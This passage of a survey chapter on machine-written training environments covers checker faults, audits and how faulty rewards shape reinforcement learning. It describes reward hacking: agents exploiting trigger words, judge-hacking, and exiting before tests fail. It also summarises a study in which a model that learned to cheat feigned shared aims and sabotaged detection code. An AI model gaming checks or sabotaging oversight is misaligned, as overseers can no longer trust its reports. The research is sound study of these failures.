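| Consistency | Follows its rules every time | Follows its rules every time | May contradict earlier replies | Drifts as the session goes on |
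| Typical error | A rule the writer got wrong | A rule for cases the recordings lack | A plausible but false reply | An object that changes or disappears |

A wrong rule in an environment's code produces the same fault whenever the same conditions arise. An agent can learn to exploit the fault, but a person can also reproduce it, find the faulty line and fix it. A neural simulator's errors can't be traced to a line of code, so the usual fix is more training data or a different prompt.

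Code is also much faster and cheaper to run. Dainese and colleagues found their programs four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model predicting each step. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) puts the price of Genie 4 at about $6.05 a minute. The agents in Dreaming in Code trained for two billion steps. At one step per frame, that much Genie 4 video would cost about $8.4 million. It would take more than three months with ten sessions at once, the most developers can run. Google's internal costs are presumably lower, and an agent may need fewer steps in a richer world.

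凤凰网 also reports a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds (about 5 to 12 frames) between a key press and its effect. A session cannot resume once it has ended, which makes it harder to estimate a solve rate, because that requires several attempts at the same task. Developers can start each attempt from the same picture, but the model may invent different surroundings beyond the picture's edges.

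## Audits of whether checkers match task descriptions

When an environment consists of code, people can read its checker and compare it with the task description. Audits do this systematically to measure how often a checker's verdict is wrong and whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

### Five kinds of mismatch

In the kitchenware shop described earlier, an agent had to refund a £38 kettle to the customer's card. A checker for that task could go wrong in at least five ways:

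- **It tests a proxy.** The checker looks only at whether the order's status is "refunded". An agent can change the status without returning any money.
- **It omits an unstated requirement.** Shop policy requires staff to confirm a refund with the customer first. The task description doesn't repeat the policy, and the checker doesn't test for it.
- **It ignores side effects.** The checker looks for a matching refund and finds one, although the agent has paid the customer twice.
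- **It accepts only one form of a correct answer.** The agent must tell the customer the amount. The checker searches the message for "£38.00" and rejects "£38".
- **It relies on evidence the agent can fake.** The checker reads the agent's last message, so "I have refunded your card" passes even if the agent never called `create_refund`.

A checker that accepts only one form of a correct answer causes false negatives. The other faults mostly cause false positives, although a model that guesses at an unstated rule may also reject correct work.

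The code that Faldor and colleagues published for OMNI-EPIC contains several checkers that don't match their task descriptions. In one task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, but the checker measures the distance from the robot to the zone, so the robot can pass by driving there without the cube. In another, the robot must climb onto a box and jump on top of a wall, but the checker accepts any contact with the wall. A third task requires a cube to be "entirely within" a zone. Its checker tests only the cube's centre, so about half the cube can be outside.

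### OMNI-EPIC's checkers and human raters

Faldor and colleagues considered using a vision-language model as the checker, but the models of the time were too inaccurate in preliminary tests. They used generated code instead and recruited 50 people online to test it. Participants read task descriptions, watched videos of the robot's attempts and judged whether it had succeeded. They were paid $0.25 per response, and each response took less than a minute. Their judgements matched the checkers' verdicts 72.7% of the time.

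The paper's appendix does not give the number of videos the participants watched, the number of attempts that they or the checkers marked as passing, or how often the participants agreed with each other. The 27.3% disagreement could therefore be mainly false positives, false negatives, or cases that people also found hard to judge.

Raw agreement can also mislead because two judges who pass most attempts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

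κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, a and b are the shares of attempts passed by the first and second judge, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose that people and the checker each pass 73% of attempts. They would agree by chance on 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%, of attempts, so an observed agreement of 73% would give a kappa of only about 0.3. If each passed half the attempts, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.46. A checker that accepted everything would also agree 73% of the time with people who pass 73% of attempts, but its kappa would be 0. The study's real pass rates are unknown, though the checkers passed 16 of 22 tasks, or 73%, in the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail.

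Agreement among people helps show whether the checker or the task is at fault. *PROBE* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human annotators who looked for policy violations by agents. The annotators disagreed with each other on one case. On the other 207, the judge missed 4 violations and flagged 121 cases in which the annotators found none. These counts imply a kappa of roughly 0.1 between the judge and the annotators. The near-perfect agreement among the annotators indicates that ambiguous cases did not cause the low kappa.

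In *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with a model checker on 87 of 100 attempts by agents that use graphical software. The researchers sampled only attempts the checker had accepted, so the result gives little information about how often the checker rejected correct work.

### Keeping the checker out of the reward

Faldor and colleagues argue that their checkers are less susceptible to reward hacking than the reward functions, because the checkers do not affect how the agent learns. This is right within a single task, where the training algorithm uses only the reward function and exploiting a flaw in the checker earns a policy no reward.

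The checker has a large influence across tasks because it decides whether a task counts as learned or goes back to the model for revision. Later tasks start from learned policies, so after a false positive, a later task can start from a policy that lacks the skill. A false negative can lead the model to simplify a task that the robot had already learned.

Two experiments in the paper suggest how much this matters. Robots succeeded on a median of 63.2% of new tasks when they started from the policy for an earlier learned task, compared with 36.8% when they trained from scratch for the same number of steps. In a single run that left failed tasks out of the prompts, robots learned 7 tasks, compared with 16 in the main run, and the generator proposed similar tasks again. The same kind of generated checker counted these successes, so the figures include its errors.

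The loop can also favour lenient checkers even though no policy trains against them. A task is more likely to enter the archive as a success if its checker is lenient, and the generator then builds on it, while tasks with overly strict checkers are more likely to end up among the failures.

A separate checker also offers less protection if it repeats the reward function's mistakes, which is a risk when a model writes both from one prompt. Like the checker in the cube task, the reward term for pushing the cube towards the zone measures the robot's distance from the zone instead of the cube's. A robot that drove to the zone without the cube would earn that part of the reward and pass the checker.

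### Veritas and checkers written without the answers

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured machine-written checkers in more detail. They compared harnesses, the programs that give a language model its instructions and tools, to find which produced the most reliable checkers.

The model that writes a checker sees the task description and the environment's starting state. It doesn't see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempt that the checker will later judge. Anyone who writes a checker for a new task has similarly limited information. The researchers kept the generating and scoring programs separate so that no answers could leak between them.

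Veritas adds three aids to an ordinary coding agent:

- **A list of evidence.** This specifies what the checker will receive when it runs, such as the conversation and the database before and after. If the database can settle a question, the conversation cannot overrule it.
- **A rule library.** The model can search 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airline work for requirements that the task leaves unstated.
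- **Nine writing principles.** For example, the checker should judge results rather than methods, and use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.

The system then tests the checker. If the checker crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as one that does nothing, the model gets one chance to repair it.

In a banking task from the paper, an agent asked for a customer's date of birth but did not record the identity check. The plain coding agent's checker accepted this based on the conversation, while the Veritas checker rejected it because the database record was missing. In an airline task, a silver member was entitled to one free bag. The coding agent Claude Code found no bags in existing bookings of that class, so its checker required zero bags and rejected a correct booking. With the library, Claude Code found a related rule and correctly inferred that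 the allowance was one bag.

To score the checkers, Zhang and colleagues built attempts whose correctness they knew from reference solutions, runs in which the agent did nothing, and near misses, such as a run without its last change to the database. They labeled the attempts with the benchmark's official checker, which first had to accept the reference solution and reject some other attempts. They examined every unexpected verdict by hand. On two of the four benchmarks, they also confirmed that deleting a check would change at least one verdict and that three repeated runs agreed. They call tasks and attempts that passed these tests "certified".

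The table gives kappa for checkers written by the model GLM-5.2. A missing verdict counts as wrong. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and TB-Science applies the same format to scientific computing.

| Benchmark and number of certified tasks | Veritas | Best of seven plain harnesses | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
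| Terminal-Bench (33) | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science (39) | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

The same model produced good or useless checkers depending on its harness. On Terminal-Bench, the plain harnesses lost points mainly because they often failed to deliver a working checker. Veritas's lead over the best plain harness is less certain, because it ranges from 0.03 to 0.08 and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08. Zhang and colleagues also developed their method on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the last two are the fairer test. In a further comparison, Veritas did better than the model company's own harness with models from Alibaba and Google, but worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

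When the generated checkers returned a verdict, they erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers returned a verdict on all but 7 of 189 attempts, but they accepted only 45% of reference solutions. They rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions.

Some checkers were too strict because their writer guessed the answer. A Terminal-Bench task asks which positions in several protein sequences have an unnamed feature, and the correct answer comes from experimental data that the checker's writer doesn't have. Two companies' own harnesses produced checkers that required a guessed answer and so rejected the reference solution. Additional information can also make checkers too strict. Kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25 when the coding agent had the evidence list and library but not the nine principles, compared with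 0.56 for the same agent with no aids. The model had written more checks, which rejected more correct attempts.

The false positive rate is low partly because of which wrong attempts the researchers built. In the protein task, Veritas's checkers tested only the format and whether every listed position held the amino acid cysteine. They would therefore accept a well-formed list of the wrong cysteines, but none of the certified attempts contained such a list, and the checkers got every verdict right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attempts by real agents may be harder to judge.

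### Faults in human-written checkers

Human-written checkers also contain many faults. For SWE-bench, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that passed this screening. A year later, researchers found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong patches.

Zhang and colleagues audited the official checkers of several benchmarks and confirmed each fault in the table by running an attempt against the real checker:

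| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | Accepts a wrong attempt or rejects a correct one |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 57 of 146 | Accepts a near miss, or cannot tell from the database whether the agent did anything |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | Gives full marks to an incomplete patch |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 33 that could be tested | Accepts a damaged result |
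| TB-Science | 3 of 39 that could be tested | Accepts a damaged result |

In Agents' Last Exam, a second model tried and failed to refute 158 suspected faults. Most of these (91) made a checker too lenient, while 29 made one too strict. One lenient checker compared only totals, so a solution could assign every record to the wrong customer and still pass.

A sixth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses a model as its judge. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it scored the same answer twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47.

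*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether checkers detect unrequested changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, while WorkArena tests agents on office software in a browser. Abrich edited correct attempts by hand, ran them and inspected the saved data separately before calling the official checker. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults to see whether their tests catch them.

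The AppWorld and WorkArena checkers were good at catching missing or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other 9 were correct because the forms' default values happened to match the request. They did much worse on unrequested changes. AppWorld's checkers accepted a duplicated action in all six tasks built from two of the 16 templates that Abrich audited. One of these two templates involves sending payment requests to colleagues. WorkArena's form checker, called once after submission, accepted all 36 forms in which the agent had also filled in a field that the task didn't mention. It includes a safeguard against this, but the evidence of the extra change had usually disappeared by the time the checker ran.

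For AppWorld, Abrich fixed the problem by adding a check on the number of new records. The revised tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct runs. In WorkArena, storing the evidence somewhere more permanent worked in a trial with 12 fields.

These counts do not show how common such faults are, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code and 48 of the 84 planned comparisons in WorkArena gave no usable result. But agents also make this kind of mistake on their own. In AppWorld's published test runs, 249 attempts created a payment request and 29 of them repeated it, although all 29 failed the task.

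Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance when an answer is written as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. When language models wrote extra tests to catch such programs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution, the same tendency that Veritas showed.

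Veritas does not establish that people write better checkers than models do. Zhang and colleagues excluded Terminal-Bench tasks whose official checkers rejected the reference solution, attributing those failures to their own set-up, so the official checkers accept every reference solution in the comparison. The researchers also removed wrong attempts that the official checkers accepted. Benchmark authors can consult a reference solution and revise their tests after seeing attempts, whereas the model wrote its checker without seeing a reference solution or any attempts. A fair comparison would give people and models the same materials and have independent judges label the attempts.

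### Defects in model-written tests

A checker for a coding task is often a set of tests, and software engineers have studied how well models write tests. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56% to 59% of model-written tests passed when run. When they hit errors, some models wrote new classes that overrode the program instead of correcting the tests.

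The failure rate for test writing depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found 72.1% of 14,320 test-writing results usable. The failure rate was 13.4% for GPT-5.4 and 65.3% for the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, which accounted for over half of the failures. Some tests failed because they expected results that the reference program did not produce. Such tests would reject a correct solution if used as checkers.

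Like GenSim's pass rates, these figures measure whether the code works, not whether it tests the right thing, which is harder. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) comes closer to measuring usefulness. Model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. However, the models received context retrieved from the projects, and the human tests were general-purpose. The result shows that models can add useful tests, but not that they would outperform a programmer given the same information and assignment.

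### When the auditor resembles the writer

A test can also run without errors but treat a wrong result as correct. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that the expected results in model-written tests can match the output of faulty programs. The same problem arises when a model audits checkers written by a similar model.

Suppose a model writes the airline checker wrongly assuming that the customer has no free bag. A copy of the model may well make the same mistake when it audits the checker. If the model also writes the reference solution, that solution will book no bags and pass. Every part of the environment is then consistent with the others, and only a comparison with the airline's actual policy can reveal the error.

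Adding auditors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 20% of faults, both will miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same faults. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimated that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Some faults also seem hard for models in general to identify. Abrich cites a test on 232 runs with harmful side effects, in which the best judge identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of runs.

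Running the code can show that a suspected fault is real. In the audit of Agents' Last Exam, one model reported 723 suspected faults, and 158 remained after a second model was instructed to refute them. Zhang and colleagues then tested 70 by building an attempt that should expose the fault. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, and the other 32 tests were inconclusive. This procedure removes false reports, but it cannot find faults that the first model did not report. The auditor did find a fault that the researchers had planted in a checker as a control, but one planted fault is too few to estimate how many the auditor misses.

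To estimate how many faults an auditor missed, people also have to inspect items that it passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports such a check in an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks. Models from two families looked for test requirements that neither the problem statement nor the code repository justified. Two of the researchers then checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Of 30 requirements that the models had not flagged, one researcher judged 3 unjustified and the other judged 1 unjustified. They also examined 15 patches that the tests had accepted and the audit had labelled wrong. One researcher agreed with the audit on 10 and the other on 12, so some verdicts remained in dispute even though the audit used two model families and a confirming test run.

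Another approach keeps the final audit separate from the system that makes repairs. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) applied this to 720 tasks in 120 machine-written web environments. A separate analysis program and the researchers each assessed whether the tasks were feasible, and the repair system used neither assessment. Of the tasks that the internal checker had marked feasible, both classified 12.4% as impossible before repair and 2.3% after. The true share of impossible tasks may be higher, because a task counted only if both classified it as impossible.

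## Experiments on how faulty checkers and environments affect training

The audit of 720 web tasks was part of a larger study, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, which also trained agents on faulty websites and on repaired versions of them. A language model generated 500 sites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each had 15 to 30 pages, a database, and tasks with checkers. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. The researchers distinguish four kinds of defect:

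- **Structural:** a link leads to a checkout page that does not exist.
- **Semantic:** a price field contains "TBD".
- **Consistency:** a product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page.
- **Feasibility:** nobody can click the "Add to cart" button.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The site gave two prices for the mouse, $24.99 and $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the database. The checker looked for a placed order, but no button could place one, so every attempt would have failed.

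The repair system combines programmed checks of links and data with language models that look for subtler faults. It fixes a fault, re-examines the affected pages and repeats. This left 3.3 defects per site and raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% for programmed checks alone. A task counts as feasible here if a search finds actions that satisfy its checker, so a task whose checker accepts the wrong purchase would still count.

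### Policies trained on raw and repaired websites

The researchers trained small policies (under 10 million parameters) for a million steps each and tested them on three existing benchmarks. The table gives their success rates.

| Training websites and reward | WebArena (180 tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
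| Repaired, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method also introduced a new reward for verified steps, such as putting the right product in the cart, so the middle row is needed to isolate the effect of repair. If the policy on raw sites was rewarded only for success, repair alone accounts for a little over half of the gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena it accounts for 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

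Another comparison better isolates the effect of impossible tasks. With the full method, policies succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on generated sites they had not seen. Without the part of the repair system that looks for impossible tasks, 75.6% of the training tasks were feasible and the success rate fell to 38.5%.

They also put individual defects back into repaired sites. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms did the most damage. Semantic defects were the most common in the raw sites, but many had little effect. They did not test the easier remedy of deleting the impossible tasks and training on the rest, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on repairing the sites.

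### Why the agent cannot tell what went wrong

An agent gets a reward of 0 both when the task is impossible and when the checker rejects a correct attempt. The training algorithm receives the same reward whether the agent, the website or the checker was at fault.

The effect depends on the algorithm. The web study used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each result with a prediction of the reward. Suppose half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves 60% of the others. If the prediction is the same for both groups, it will be 0.3. An agent that takes all the right steps on an impossible task gets a reward of 0, which is 0.3 less than predicted, so PPO makes those steps less likely on working sites too.

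Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task learn nothing if the task is impossible or its checker rejects every correct attempt. If the checker rejects only some correct attempts, such as those that write "£38" instead of "£38.00", training favours the accepted form. Running a reference solution can distinguish an impossible task from a faulty checker, because a checker that rejects a correct solution is wrong.

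### How much signal a faulty checker leaves

For checkers that make random errors, a short calculation gives the loss of signal. Let FPR be the false positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. A correct attempt earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

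J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Now let q be the share of attempts that are really correct. The average reward is

q(1 − FNR) + (1 − q)FPR = FPR + Jq.

The algorithm reinforces an attempt according to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds this average:

- correct attempt: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + Jq) = J(1 − q)
- wrong attempt: FPR − (FPR + Jq) = −Jq

With a perfect checker, J = 1 and the advantages are 1 − q for correct attempts and −q for wrong ones. A faulty checker multiplies both by J. If FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.3, then J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. With 40% of attempts correct, the advantages halve from +0.6 and −0.4 to +0.3 and −0.2. A checker that guesses by coin toss has J = 0 and provides no training signal. When J is negative, wrong attempts earn more reward on average than correct ones.

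Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of training on this factor. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that also divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, their simplest model gives

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The model predicts that if J is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly, taking an estimated two times as many steps or so when J = 0.5. Dividing by σ can weaken the signal further. In the example above, if only 10% of attempts are correct, the faulty checker leaves about 35% of the normalised signal instead of half.

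They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing the verdicts of the test suites. The model solved about 12.8% of separate validation problems before training. Each result is an average of five runs:

| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
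| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Runs with a higher J did better. There was almost no learning at J = 0, and training collapsed when J was just below zero. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be because most attempts were wrong, so accepting 70% of the wrong ones made the rewards vary more, and GRPO then divided the signal by a larger standard deviation σ.

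Random errors can have lasting effects too. Many training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and according to Rad and colleagues' theory, the final accuracy then depends on J. The effect of errors also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J averaged 0.4.

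### Errors that the agent can trigger

The calculation treats the error rates as fixed and unrelated to what an attempt looks like. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "python", and that 1% of wrong answers contain it. J starts at 0.99. If the model learns to write "python" in every answer, the false positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately added errors of this kind to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new test problem was correct.

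| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
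| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo finished well below its best result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The models could still earn rewards for correct sums without using the formula marker. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

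False positives that the models could trigger were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, so learning stalled.

The two trigger words led to different results because they came with different habits. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Models that learned to write "python" produced code-like text and then invented its output, since they could not run the code. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

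C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain t.

True advantage here means the advantage a correct checker would give. In a further experiment, they trained one model for each of 51 three-word triggers. The phrase "to the result" was common and was associated with correct work (C = 0.27), and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but was associated with poor work (C = −0.13). That model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. The rarer phrase "let me verify" also had a negative C, but the model trained on it never learned to exploit it and reached 89% accuracy.

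A low error rate at the start therefore does little to protect training. When the researchers allowed errors on only one side of the true value, which halved the range of accepted wrong answers, the checker made fewer mistakes at first but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough to remove most of the harm where training had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct work.

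### Errors that nobody planted

Planting errors lets researchers compare every verdict with the truth, but planted faults may be simpler or easier to find than those in real checkers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used faults already present in the tests for a set of basic Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three model families tested, which matches the theory's prediction for positive J. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs. This reward was concentrated in tasks that an inspection before training could identify. Some tasks can therefore keep rewarding errors even when overall accuracy barely changes.

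Language models used as judges have natural weaknesses that are easy to trigger. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge tended to accept answers containing phrases that typically introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a related problem with an agent that uses software. Its 800 human-written scenarios are set in a simulated phone. The checker compares each action that changes something in the simulation with a reference solution, using exact matching for items such as record numbers and a language model for free text. During reinforcement learning, an agent found ways to get inadequate text past this language model, which the researchers call "judge-hacking".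 The checker now includes tests against such exploits.

The Gaia2 checker matched human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. The reported precision and recall imply a J of about 0.95 for the checker and 0.5 for the model alone. These figures come from recorded attempts, but training can produce attempts unlike any in the sample.

Some false positives neither discourage a mistake nor encourage it during training. Abrich points out that this would be true of AppWorld's checkers, which give full reward even when an agent makes a duplicate payment request. Three published training methods use a task set that includes the affected payment tasks.

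The website study is the only one of these experiments in which a language model wrote whole environments along with their checkers, but it examined impossible tasks more closely than false positives. Rad and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to checkers for short coding and arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents' longer tasks, although Agent World Model's comparison of three checkers comes close. In the Veritas audit, generated checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Such errors usually did less harm than false positives in the arithmetic experiments, but a trained agent may find false positives that the audit's prepared attempts did not reveal. A model that is also rewarded for writing the tasks may have a reason to write faulty ones.

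### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

The experiments above measured harm to the skill being trained. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, looked for wider effects. The researchers took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. One cheat was to make the program exit and report success before the tests could fail.

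The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

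Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider effects, and more varied safety training reduced them. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread. The consequences of the same false positives therefore depended on how the instructions presented the exploit, which neither J nor the checker's error rate measures.

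The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose vulnerable environments, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary training. They also did not compare machine-written environments with human-written ones. A loophole could have the same effect in either, but a generator that repeats one faulty checker across thousands of tasks would give an agent many more chances to learn to exploit it.

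## Measurements of diversity in machine-written task sets

Agent World Model's pipeline wrote 1,000 environments, but an agent learns little from the thousandth if it needs only skills the agent already learned from the others. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how varied a set of tasks is. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of kinds of task, balance is how evenly the tasks are divided among those kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ. For example, pushing a box and crossing a bridge differ more than pushing a red box and pushing a blue one.

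### Counts and average distances

The simplest measures count distinct names, objects or topics. Wang and colleagues counted the topics in Agent World Model and found that the number kept rising as the set grew. They also compared the code and found almost no duplicate functions across environments. Such counts are easy to check, but a set can cover many topics and still devote most of its tasks to one of them. Counts of names also treat "refund an order" and "reimburse a purchase" as different tasks.

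Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The most common measure, mean pairwise distance, is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with three different language models and got mean distances of 0.31 to 0.35. They conclude that the diversity comes from the pipeline, not the model. However, the averages do not show how much the environments differed from one model to another.

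Duplicates also barely change the average. Suppose a generator writes 500 environments with a mean distance of 0.34 and then copies each one. The mean falls only to 0.3397. Wang and colleagues report that embedding diversity stayed stable as their set grew, and take this as a sign that new environments kept adding new content. If they used the same average, adding copies would also have kept it stable. Their topic counts and code comparison are better evidence of new content.

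### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. For n tasks, it starts with an n × n table K of the similarities between all pairs. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ ),

where zero eigenvalues add nothing. When tasks are either identical or wholly different, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the shares of the set that each kind takes up.

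For example, take three copies of task A and one wholly different task B:

```
      A  A  A  B
  A   1  1  1  0
  A   1  1  1  0
  A   1  1  1  0
  B   0  0  0  1
```

After division by 4, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The sum is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and exp(0.562) is about 1.75. The set contains two kinds of task, but the score is below 2 because three of the four tasks are the same kind.

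The next table compares three measures on sets of this sort:

| Set of tasks | Distinct kinds | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one task, 1 other | 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 tasks, 50 kinds in equal shares | 50 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 1,000 tasks, 100 kinds in equal shares | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,000 tasks, 100 kinds, one of them filling 901 places | 100 | 0.19 | 2.2 |

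Increasing the number of kinds from 50 to 100 barely changes the mean distance but doubles the Vendi score. In the last row, the generator writes 100 different tasks and then repeats one of them 900 times, a collapse that a count of kinds does not detect.

With real embeddings, the Vendi score is harder to interpret because different tasks from one generator rarely have a similarity of 0. If 50 tasks are all different but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only about 5.8. Comparing scores from the same embedding model is therefore safer than interpreting a single score as the number of distinct tasks.

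Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied one of the three properties at a time and scored how accurately each measure ranked the sets, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Graph Entropy, which uses a network of links between embeddings, had the highest average score at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. They advise against using mean pairwise distance. Some results changed with the embedding model, and the measures may behave differently on program code than on Wikipedia sentences.

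### OMNI-EPIC's coverage and progress scores

To calculate cell coverage, Faldor and colleagues embed each task's description and code, then use principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the two dimensions along which they vary most. They lay a grid over the resulting plane and count the cells that contain at least one task.

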